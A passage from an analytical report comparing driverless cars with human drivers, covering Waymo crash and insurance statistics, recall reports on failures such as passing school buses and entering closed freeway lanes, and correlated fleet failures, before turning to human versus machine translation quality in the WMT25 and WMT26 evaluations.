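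Their method starts from crashes instead of miles, so it measures what share of each group's crashes happens in each situation. This can mislead, as Waymo's own counts show. The human benchmark has 169 front-to-rear injury crashes and 854 others, while Waymo has 88 and 94. The odds that an injury crash is front-to-rear are therefore 4.7 times as high for Waymo, even though its cars have such crashes about half as often per mile as human drivers do.

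A ratio of two for turns could likewise be consistent with fewer crashes per turn. The study also predates most of Waymo's driving and includes cars with a human at the wheel. Its finding on turns probably doesn't apply to Waymo's current cars, given the 96% reduction at intersections, where many turns take place. Its finding on low light is harder to dismiss. Testing it would require crash rates by time of day, but the official estimates of human mileage used for the benchmark are yearly averages.

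### Why the cars seldom hit others but still get hit

In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

A driver can almost always avoid hitting the car in front by keeping a safe distance, watching the road and braking in time, and a driverless car's software controls all three. Whether the car behind stops in time depends mostly on the person driving it. The driverless car can help a little by slowing early and smoothly, but it may be unable to avoid being hit if the driver behind is looking at a phone.

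Waymo's figure of 48% fits this explanation well. The benchmark counts both cars in a two-car front-to-rear crash, the one that strikes and the one that is struck. A driver who never hit anyone from behind but was hit as often as everyone else would therefore have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes than average.

Airbags deploy mostly in vehicles that hit something front-first, and seldom in vehicles struck from behind. In about two-thirds of the benchmark's airbag crashes, the airbag deployed in the driver's own vehicle. For Waymo the share was about one-sixth, so in most of its airbag crashes another vehicle probably took the hard frontal impact.

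Intersections show that the cars also protect themselves from other people's mistakes. In a typical intersection crash, one driver fails to yield and the other has the right of way. A car that always yielded but made no allowance for anyone else would avoid only about half of these crashes. To avoid 96% of them, Waymo's cars must also be braking or steering away when another driver runs a red light or turns across their path. (They may also take routes with fewer difficult turns, which the benchmark would not reflect.)

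In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Arizona, the software avoided 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had not started the crash. Braking helps when the danger comes from ahead or from the side, as it usually does at an intersection, but makes things worse when the danger comes from behind.

IIHS found that human drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit each other. The cars may still cause some of these crashes by braking when a person would not, such as for a plastic bag, because the driver behind can't easily predict it. But any harm from odd braking must be smaller than the benefit of whatever else the cars do well.

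The margin may be much smaller for crashes with injuries. The benchmark of 169 implies that human drivers would have struck someone else about 85 times and been struck about as often. If Waymo's cars struck others 91% less often in these crashes too, they did so about 8 times and were struck in the other 80 of their 88 crashes. That would be only 5% below the human level. This estimate is rough, because it applies a rate from one set of crashes to another and because pile-ups don't divide neatly into striking and being struck. But it gives little reason to think that Waymo's cars are much better than people at avoiding injury crashes in which they are hit from behind.

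It can be unclear how much a driverless car contributed to a crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car in Palo Alto that stopped within a crosswalk during a right turn to yield to a cyclist. The cyclist, who was crossing against a red light, rode into the car's side, but might have passed safely if the car had kept moving.

To find out how often the car's braking contributes to a crash, researchers would need to compare how hard and how suddenly Waymo's cars and human drivers braked before someone hit them. Waymo's sensors record this, but records of human drivers' crashes seldom include it. A fair comparison would also need human-driven taxis, since taxis stop at the kerb more often than private cars. No public data set gives both the crashes and the mileage of human-driven taxis.

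### What human drivers do wrong

In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh agreed that the cars do better because they don't eat at the wheel, chat on the phone or turn round to shout at children, calling this "literally correct". Teoh added that they don't get drunk and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed.

These habits account for a large part of the harm on US roads. According to NHTSA, about 30% of road deaths in 2023 involved alcohol-impaired drivers and about 29% involved speeding. Distraction was reported in 8%, but that figure is probably too low because police often cannot prove that a driver was looking at a phone.

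Each habit tends to produce particular types of crash:

- **Alcohol and drowsiness** make drivers drift out of their lane or misjudge a bend, so they often lead to single-vehicle crashes. These fell by 97%. In the IIHS data, no Waymo car had ever run off the road into trees, as Teoh pointed out.
- **Distraction** leads drivers to hit whatever is in front of them. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who looks away for two seconds travels 88 feet without seeing the road. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often.
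- **Failure to yield** causes many crashes at intersections and with pedestrians and cyclists. Some drivers ignore a signal, while others look but miss a person on a crossing or misjudge the speed of an approaching car. These three types fell by 96%, 93% and 86%.
- **Speed** makes every type of crash more likely and more harmful. The energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, so a car at 40 miles per hour carries 78% more energy than the same car at 30.

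Lateral crashes, which fell by 82%, often happen when a driver changes lanes without checking the blind spot. Waymo's sensors cover all sides of the car at once.

Matching causes to crash types in this way is an inference. The 389 missing intersection crashes never happened, so nobody can investigate how many would have involved a drunk driver and how many a distracted one. Part of the reduction could also come from the cars themselves, since Waymo's are newer than the average car on the road.

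Vehicle age seems to explain little of the difference in insurance claims between Waymo's driverless cars and human-driven ones. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over about 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven vehicles. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. For property damage claims, the reductions were 88% and 86%.

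### The 94% figure

In a survey that NHTSA published in 2015, based on crashes investigated between 2005 and 2007, investigators assigned the "critical reason" for 94% of crashes to a driver. The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events that led to a crash, and NHTSA warned that it was neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Advocates of driverless cars nonetheless often state that human error causes 94% of crashes, and that removing the human driver would therefore prevent nearly all of them.

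The last failure before a crash is often one of several. A driver who brakes too late on a wet bend with a badly placed sign has made an error, but a better sign might also have prevented the crash. The survey's method attributes the whole crash to the driver.

Even if human error were the only cause of 94% of crashes, replacing one driver with a machine would not prevent 94% of that vehicle's crashes. The machine may make its own errors, and human drivers will still hit the car. The front-to-rear figures show that even a nearly faultless car can get hit about as often as any other. Removing human error could cut crashes by 94% only if no human drivers were left on the road.

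Finally, the 94% figure doesn't measure how often people crash, because it leaves out the miles they drive without crashing. Human drivers could account for 94% of crashes whether they crashed once in a thousand miles or once in a million. The survey's breakdown of the errors is more useful. Of the crashes assigned to drivers, 41% involved a failure to recognise a hazard, mostly through inattention or distraction, and 33% involved a bad decision, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap. Better sensors can help with recognition failures, but avoiding bad decisions depends on how cautiously the designers make the car drive.

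### How well the comparison holds up

The most obvious weakness in the comparison is that human drivers under-report crashes. Waymo's human benchmark includes an upward correction based on a national NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, though the true share may differ from city to city. Without the correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. The airbag comparison, which uses no such correction, shows a reduction of 82%.

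Minor crashes are much harder to compare. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and no one knows how often human drivers have such collisions. Robotaxis also carry expensive sensors, so, as IIHS points out, a slight knock that would be cheap to repair on an ordinary car can push a robotaxi over the damage threshold for reporting.

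Since June 2025, federal data on minor crashes have also overrepresented those in which the automated car hit something. Companies must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, they must report it only if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. The data may therefore omit a crash in which a van taps a robotaxi. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing minor crashes with a human benchmark for this reason. A reader who counted the newer reports without knowing the rule would conclude that the cars had started hitting things more often.

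The choice of places also matters. The table below compares Waymo's injury figures with the IIHS results, which cover all police-reportable crashes through 2024.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Change, by Waymo's count | Change in all police-reportable crashes, by IIHS's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
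| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, but the benchmark varies more than threefold, so the percentage reduction in a city depends heavily on the benchmark. Los Angeles has the smallest reduction partly because human drivers there have relatively few injury crashes per mile.

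The two counts disagree most in San Francisco. This may be partly because Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving, and partly because Californian police records leave out many crashes that only damage property. The missing records would make human drivers look safer in the IIHS count, which includes such crashes, but they should have had the same effect in Los Angeles, where IIHS found a reduction of 71%.

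The disagreement matters because San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so the city's benchmark affects the size of the overall reduction in injury crashes. Without San Francisco, the reduction would still be about 73%, compared with 82% when the city is included.

The Austin result is much weaker evidence. Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, so IIHS had few crashes to analyze, and a difference of one or two could have reversed the result. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

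The comparison with human drivers does not match every driving condition. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark cannot account for this. None of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a separate comparison. People crash less often per mile on freeways, but at higher speeds, so a record from city streets is weak evidence of how the cars would do there.

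The cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure and could make the injury figures look better. This should not affect the airbag figures, because airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%, so empty cars cannot explain much of the reduction.

All of these counts include crashes regardless of fault. This avoids arguments over blame, but it makes the counts an imperfect measure of the car's own mistakes. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and another driver probably made the error in most of those. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions and concluded that automated cars were unlikely to be the main contributor to a crash. The counts also exclude some harm that the cars may cause. If a robotaxi stops in the road and a driver swerves around it into a third car, neither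 Waymo's figures nor the benchmark would include the robotaxi, because nothing touched it.

Another concern is that Waymo writes the crash reports, supplies the mileage and publishes most of the research. However, the reports are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, and NHTSA can investigate gaps in them. Goodall, an outside researcher interviewed for Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, called Waymo "the best of the companies doing this". The IIHS study is a stronger reason for confidence, but it required reading hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, a method Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow.

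The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, because they are part of normal traffic. Waymo's results show that its cars are safer than this mixture, but not whether they are safer than a sober, attentive driver. To calculate that driver's crash rate, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, which nobody has measured. Waymo compares its software with a simulated driver of this kind, but only in individual scenarios.

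### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

None of this can be generalized to other companies. From 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since stopped running robotaxis, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. Without the other companies' mileage, we cannot tell from these counts which cars were safest. The counts also combine crashes on driverless trips with crashes on supervised ones.

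Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied, and at first put an employee in each car to supervise. The company publishes crash and mileage figures for its driver-assistance software, but these cover Level 2 driving, in which a person must supervise, so they measure the person and the software together. A low crash rate could mean that the software seldom errs or that drivers usually catch its errors, and in the second case crashes would rise sharply without a driver.

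Chinese companies such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis. US reporting rules do not cover their driving in China, and the American benchmarks would be wrong for Chinese streets. A fair comparison would need their driverless mileage, a full list of their crashes and local drivers' rate of equally severe crashes.

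## Driving failures that people rarely produce

Driverless cars crash less often than people, but they sometimes fail in ways that human drivers rarely do. A car may stop correctly for a school bus and then drive past it while children are getting off, or pass between the cones that close a freeway lane. Most of these failures injure nobody, so they hardly affect crash rates. But all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a flaw can appear in thousands of them, though one update can correct it everywhere.

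The most detailed evidence on causes comes from recall reports. A company must file one with NHTSA when it finds a safety defect, even if every car has already received the repair as a software update. The explanations in Waymo's reports are the company's own.

### Objects that the sensors detected and the software misread

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid emergency stops for false alarms.

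Human drivers kill many pedestrians on dark roads, usually because they notice them too late, whereas Uber's car detected Herzberg in time to stop. A person who couldn't tell whether the shape ahead was a bicycle or a shopping trolley would still have seen that it was crossing the road. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changes.

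A Waymo recall in November 2026 may involve a similar loss of recent information. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

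Driving software can also reject a correct measurement in favor of its own estimate. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, reports that Cruise's model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar readings that showed its true position. People run into buses when they are distracted or following too closely. An attentive driver would not have needed to estimate where the bus ended, because its back was in plain view. Cruise updated the software and recalled 300 cars.

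A worse misreading followed in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too and came to a stop. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging the woman about 20 feet. A human driver would almost certainly have known they had hit someone, and very few would have moved the car before checking where she was. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep a car still after such a crash.

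Waymo's cars have hit gates and chains strung across the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, so some were sensing errors and others were planning errors. People can also miss a thin chain, but they can often tell from the posts, or from the look of a private driveway, that the way is closed. Waymo was already improving the software when NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024, and all 1,212 affected cars had a new version by 26 December that year.

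### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side, and wait until the bus is ready to leave. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and approached the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm.

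Waymo traced a series of such failures to a software update released in August 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo programs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include buses. The update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The car had detected the bus and applied the right rule, but a less important rule then overrode it.

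People also pass school buses illegally, because they are impatient or don't notice the bus. But a driver who has stopped for one has little reason to set off again while its stop arm is still out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It changed the software to prioritise staying stopped for the bus, and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025.

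### Closed freeway lanes

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. One similar event had happened in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which could occur separately or together, for cars entering closed lanes in freeway construction zones. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. It also gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, so a car might enter a closed lane to keep clear of something in an open one.

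Drunk and distracted drivers also drive into roadworks, but an attentive driver treats a row of cones as a barrier, even where the gaps are wide enough for a car, and knows that workers may be on the other side. Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after the Bay Area incidents. Its updated software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all the cars had the update by 29 June.

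### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo's cars stopped mid-trip, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars had read the dark signals correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

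When a junction's traffic lights lose power, human drivers take turns, sometimes badly, without needing anyone's permission to cross. Waymo's cars were all waiting for the same group of remote workers, so one car's request could delay a car across town. Waymo responded with an update that gives each car information about regional power cuts, so that it can proceed with more confidence.

### Incidents in which people did no better

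A machine's error can look less peculiar when human drivers in the same place do the same thing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based on video, of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed it.

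Five human drivers passed the bus illegally, and the Waymo car did so only after a sixth person gave it the wrong answer. The error was therefore partly human, and the car had at first behaved better than the drivers around it. Its weakness was that it needed human help with a question that any of those drivers could have answered by looking.

A crash in Santa Monica is harder to judge. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that its model estimated an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. An impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6.

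If Waymo's figures are right, the car's fast reaction probably spared the child a worse injury. But the figures cover only what happened after the child appeared. A careful person might already have been driving more slowly, because it was drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the setting.

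NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a flaw that may cause a Waymo car on a faster road to slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. People make the same mistake, sometimes fatally, when they misjudge the depth of the water.

### Harms that a crash rate leaves out

A crash rate counts only collisions, so it misses illegal manoeuvres that happen to end safely, such as violations by Waymo's cars around school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 of these violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Robot Report adds that in one of the Austin cases, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

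Illegal passes of stopped school buses should also be counted per stopped bus encountered rather than per mile, because a car can make this error only when it meets one. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes its November update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Checking that would require the rate per stopped bus for both Waymo and human drivers. The recall report mentions that Waymo's safety board looked at human rates of illegal passing, but does not give them.

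Crash rates also omit delays to emergency services. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the person harmed may be a patient several streets away, who won't appear in any crash report. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026) reports that more than 60 Waymo cars had to be moved after the power cut in San Francisco, and that some had blocked first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching the company.

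The problem also occurs outside power cuts. Transport Topics also reports that NHTSA wrote to automated-car companies in July 2026 because some cars had driven through emergency scenes and ignored flares and traffic cones. IEEE Spectrum describes earlier cases in which Cruise's cars drove through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines. A sleeping robotaxi passenger can take up an emergency crew's time too, if someone calls 911 because the passenger isn't responding. California now lets local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

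Stalled traffic is usually a smaller harm, but it affects more people. A car that holds up 60 people for ten minutes each causes ten hours of delay in total. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in gridlock over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Human drivers also cause delays when they run out of fuel, double-park or have crashes that close roads. A fair comparison would count these delays too, and a fleet with fewer crashes should cause fewer of them.

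### Shared failures

A shared failure is a flaw present in every copy of a system, so many copies can fail in the same way or at the same time. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars, about as many as the school-bus recall covered, and each car fails on one day in 3,000. If the cars fail independently, the fleet will average one failure per day. The variance, a measure of how widely the daily count spreads around its average, is also about 1. Most days would have no more than two failures, and a day with ten or more would come about once in 25,000 years.

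Now suppose instead that a common trigger stops every car on one day in 3,000, and that nothing goes wrong on any other day. The average is still one failure a day. But the count is now 3,000 on one day in about eight years and zero on all the others, which gives

variance = 3,000² × (1/3,000) × (2,999/3,000) = 2,999

Two fleets can have the same failure rate per mile even if their failures are distributed very differently over time. One fleet might need only one tow truck, while the other needs none for years and then 3,000 on a single day.

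Most real fleets will fall somewhere between these two cases. If n is the number of cars, p is each car's chance of failing on a given day and ρ is the correlation between any two cars' failures, then

variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When two cars fail equally often, the correlation between their failures, ρ, equals kappa, the error consistency score. In a large fleet, even a small correlation greatly increases the variance. With 3,000 cars, a ρ of 0.01 raises it from about 1 to about 31.

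A shared failure can also stay hidden for a long time. In three years, the fleet with independent failures would have about 1,100 of them, enough to measure the rate closely. The fleet with the common trigger would have a 69% chance of no failures over the same period.

In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes, and the software in both cars wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. One human driver might have misjudged it too, but two in a row would be less likely to make the same mistake, because people differ in how cautiously they approach something unfamiliar.

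The freeway incidents show the same clustering. Waymo's recall report gives dates for 13 incidents in which cars entered construction zones, all between 11 April and 18 May 2026, and mentions other events without dates. Seven of the 13 happened on one day. If they had fallen at random over those 38 days, the chance of that would have been less than one in a million. Several cars with the same software probably encountered the same roadworks, or very similar ones.

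Cars that share a remote service can also fail together, even when their driving software works. Waymo's cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights had lost power, but many of them needed the same remote staff on the same afternoon. IEEE Spectrum describes an earlier case in which 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's operations centre and trapped another driver among them.

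Human errors are also partly correlated. Fog or black ice can cause dozens of crashes in one morning. But some drivers slow down and others stay at home, so the same hazard rarely causes nearly all of them to crash.

### Correcting every car at once

Because the cars share the same software, a flaw can affect all of them, but a single update can also fix them all, which is impossible with human drivers. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to send out a fix for the school-bus flaw, and 18 days later every affected car had it. If 3,000 people had the same bad habit, a city would need years of publicity and enforcement to change it, and some of them would still keep the habit.

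Updates can introduce errors just as quickly. The August 2025 release that caused the school-bus flaw reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo releases software in stages, which can expose a flaw before every car has it, but the staged release did not catch this one in time.

The table shows what happened after four of Waymo's corrections.

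| Flaw | Correction complete | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 26 December 2024 | The recall report of May 2025 lists no later collisions |
| School buses | 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified came after this date |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 (interim limits) | Waymo suspended service in four cities in May, after cars drove into flooded areas |
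| Freeway construction zones | 29 June 2026 | Eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November |

Only the correction for gates and chains appears to have worked at the first attempt, and Waymo claims only that it greatly reduced the likelihood of a collision. A few months without a collision could also be partly luck, because sixteen collisions in two years is only one every six or seven weeks.

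The school-bus correction did not end the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction was adequate. Waymo, quoted by the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Both statements could be true. The flaw had been in the fleet for only about two months before the correction, so the later period is much longer. If there were 12 incidents in the first eight weeks and 18 in the next 24, most would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate had halved. The total count is confidential in NHTSA's filing, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. A halved rate would still mean that the correction fell well short of removing the error from the whole fleet.

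An error can return after a correction partly because the same illegal manoeuvre may have several causes. Waymo's correction stopped its cars from treating the free movement of buses as more important than staying stopped. It could not have prevented the incident of 12 January 2026, in which a remote worker gave the wrong answer. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the other incidents.

The freeway correction failed more clearly. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone in the autumn. A day later, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway trips "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. In November Waymo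 recalled all 4,488 of its cars, this time without a software remedy ready. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

Roadworks differ from one site to the next, which may be why the June update was not enough. Engineers can fix how the software responds to one layout of cones and still leave it unable to handle another. A person who knows what cones mean can usually handle a new layout.

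Where an update has not worked, Waymo has kept its cars out of the conditions they can't handle. It stopped freeway trips across the US in November 2026. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it also paused its whole San Francisco service that month ahead of storms, because its cars had caused traffic backups during flooding the week before. This is an advantage of a centrally run fleet, since no authority could take every human driver off the freeways at such short notice. Avoiding bad conditions also makes the fleet's safety record slightly easier to achieve, because human drivers' crash rates include crashes during storms.

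## Machine translation: fewer errors of meaning, and errors that are harder to see

Error consistency relies on scoring each answer as right or wrong, which doesn't suit translation because a sentence has many acceptable translations. Instead, bilingual judges mark the errors in the human and machine translations and compare the totals or an overall score. By this method, the strongest systems now match or beat professional translators on many texts, though the result depends heavily on the language, who produced the human translation and how closely the judges look.

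### How judges mark and score a translation

Suppose a German medicine leaflet reads "Nehmen Sie nicht mehr als zwei Tabletten pro Tag", which means "Do not take more than two tablets a day". A system translates it as "Take more than two tablets in the day."

Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a translator marks each error with a type and a severity. The standard weights are 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*).

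| Words marked | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take" (should be "Do not take") | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "in the day" (should be "a day") | Fluency | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

ESA (Error Span Annotation) is simpler. The annotator marks the same two errors as major and minor, without giving a type, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. This sentence might get 20. Rankings use that score, and the marks are mainly meant to make annotators notice the errors before they choose a number.

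Neither method measures harm directly. Under MQM, five clumsy phrases carry the same penalty as one missing "not", and a wrong dose is penalized like any other major error.

### WMT25: people ahead in Icelandic, machines ahead in Russian

The Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT, runs the best-known annual test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which used recent news, social media posts, speech, fiction and other texts. For news, speech and social media, the organisers kept the documents that a model predicted would be hardest to translate. Professional agencies produced the human translations. Annotators judged these alongside machine translations, of which there were 18 or more in most of the 16 language pairs. They used MQM for two pairs and ESA for the rest.

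Human translations existed for 15 of the 16 pairs and reached the top group in only six. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, was in the top group of machines in 14 pairs, though in four of those only the human translation ranked above it. The table gives the ESA scores for every pair that had both a human translation and ESA ratings, except Maasai.

| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Human lead |
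|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | +9.9 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | +4.3 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | +3.4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | +1.5 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | −2.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | −2.8 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | −3.0 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | −4.2 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | −5.5 |
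| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 |

Most of the difference between the two extremes comes from the human score, which was 17 points higher in Icelandic than in Russian, while Gemini's was 6 points lower. Models have far more Russian than Icelandic text to learn from, but that can explain only part of the difference.

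The human translations came from different agencies because a different partner sponsored each language pair. Icelandic translators with 3 to 25 years of experience rated the Icelandic translations, and paid workers on the Toloka platform rated the Russian ones, so their scores are not strictly comparable. But the Russian human translation also got the lowest average score from two AI judges, which suggests that it was weak.

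Kocmi and colleagues warn that the human translations, though professional, may contain errors and may not have been revised as sworn or published translations are. Annotators' own taste in style and vocabulary may also have lowered the human translations' scores. Kocmi told Slator that the translators were tired and under time pressure, and were not allowed to start from machine output. WMT25 therefore compares machines with ordinary commissioned translation under a deadline, which is well short of the best that people can do. However, the choice of texts favoured the human translators, since the organisers picked many of them for being hard for machines.

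The ratings contain errors. A translation researcher who examined the Serbian results found nonexistent words that annotators had left unmarked and correct passages that they had marked as wrong. The researcher re-rated 40 documents and also marked "rewards", passages that depart from the original wording but keep its full meaning and sound completely natural. Gemini still beat the human translation on both score and error rate. Machines evidently produce idiomatic phrasing too, since rewards covered about 3.5% of the words in Gemini's translation, compared with about 4% in the human translation and nearly 6% in the output of GemTrans, a mid-table system that also made many grammatical errors.

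In Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, scores that rate both translations as close to worthless. Such a low score for a professional translation suggests that something was wrong with the translation or the rating, and the four annotators agreed with each other very little.

### WMT26: people back in front, narrowly

In a change from earlier rounds, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output and left many language pairs with no human translation. Some translators still worked from scratch, so the round included two kinds of human entry.

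*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the released ratings, which cover 48 systems and contain 561,481 marked errors. The researchers had earlier entered a system of their own. Across the 16 language pairs studied, human translation from scratch had the highest average score of all 44 entries. Corrected machine output came eighth when every passage was weighted equally and second when every document was.

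First place is weaker evidence than it looks because annotators rated different entries on different subsets of the texts, and only six of the 16 language pairs had human translations. Those six include Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where human translators had already won in 2025.

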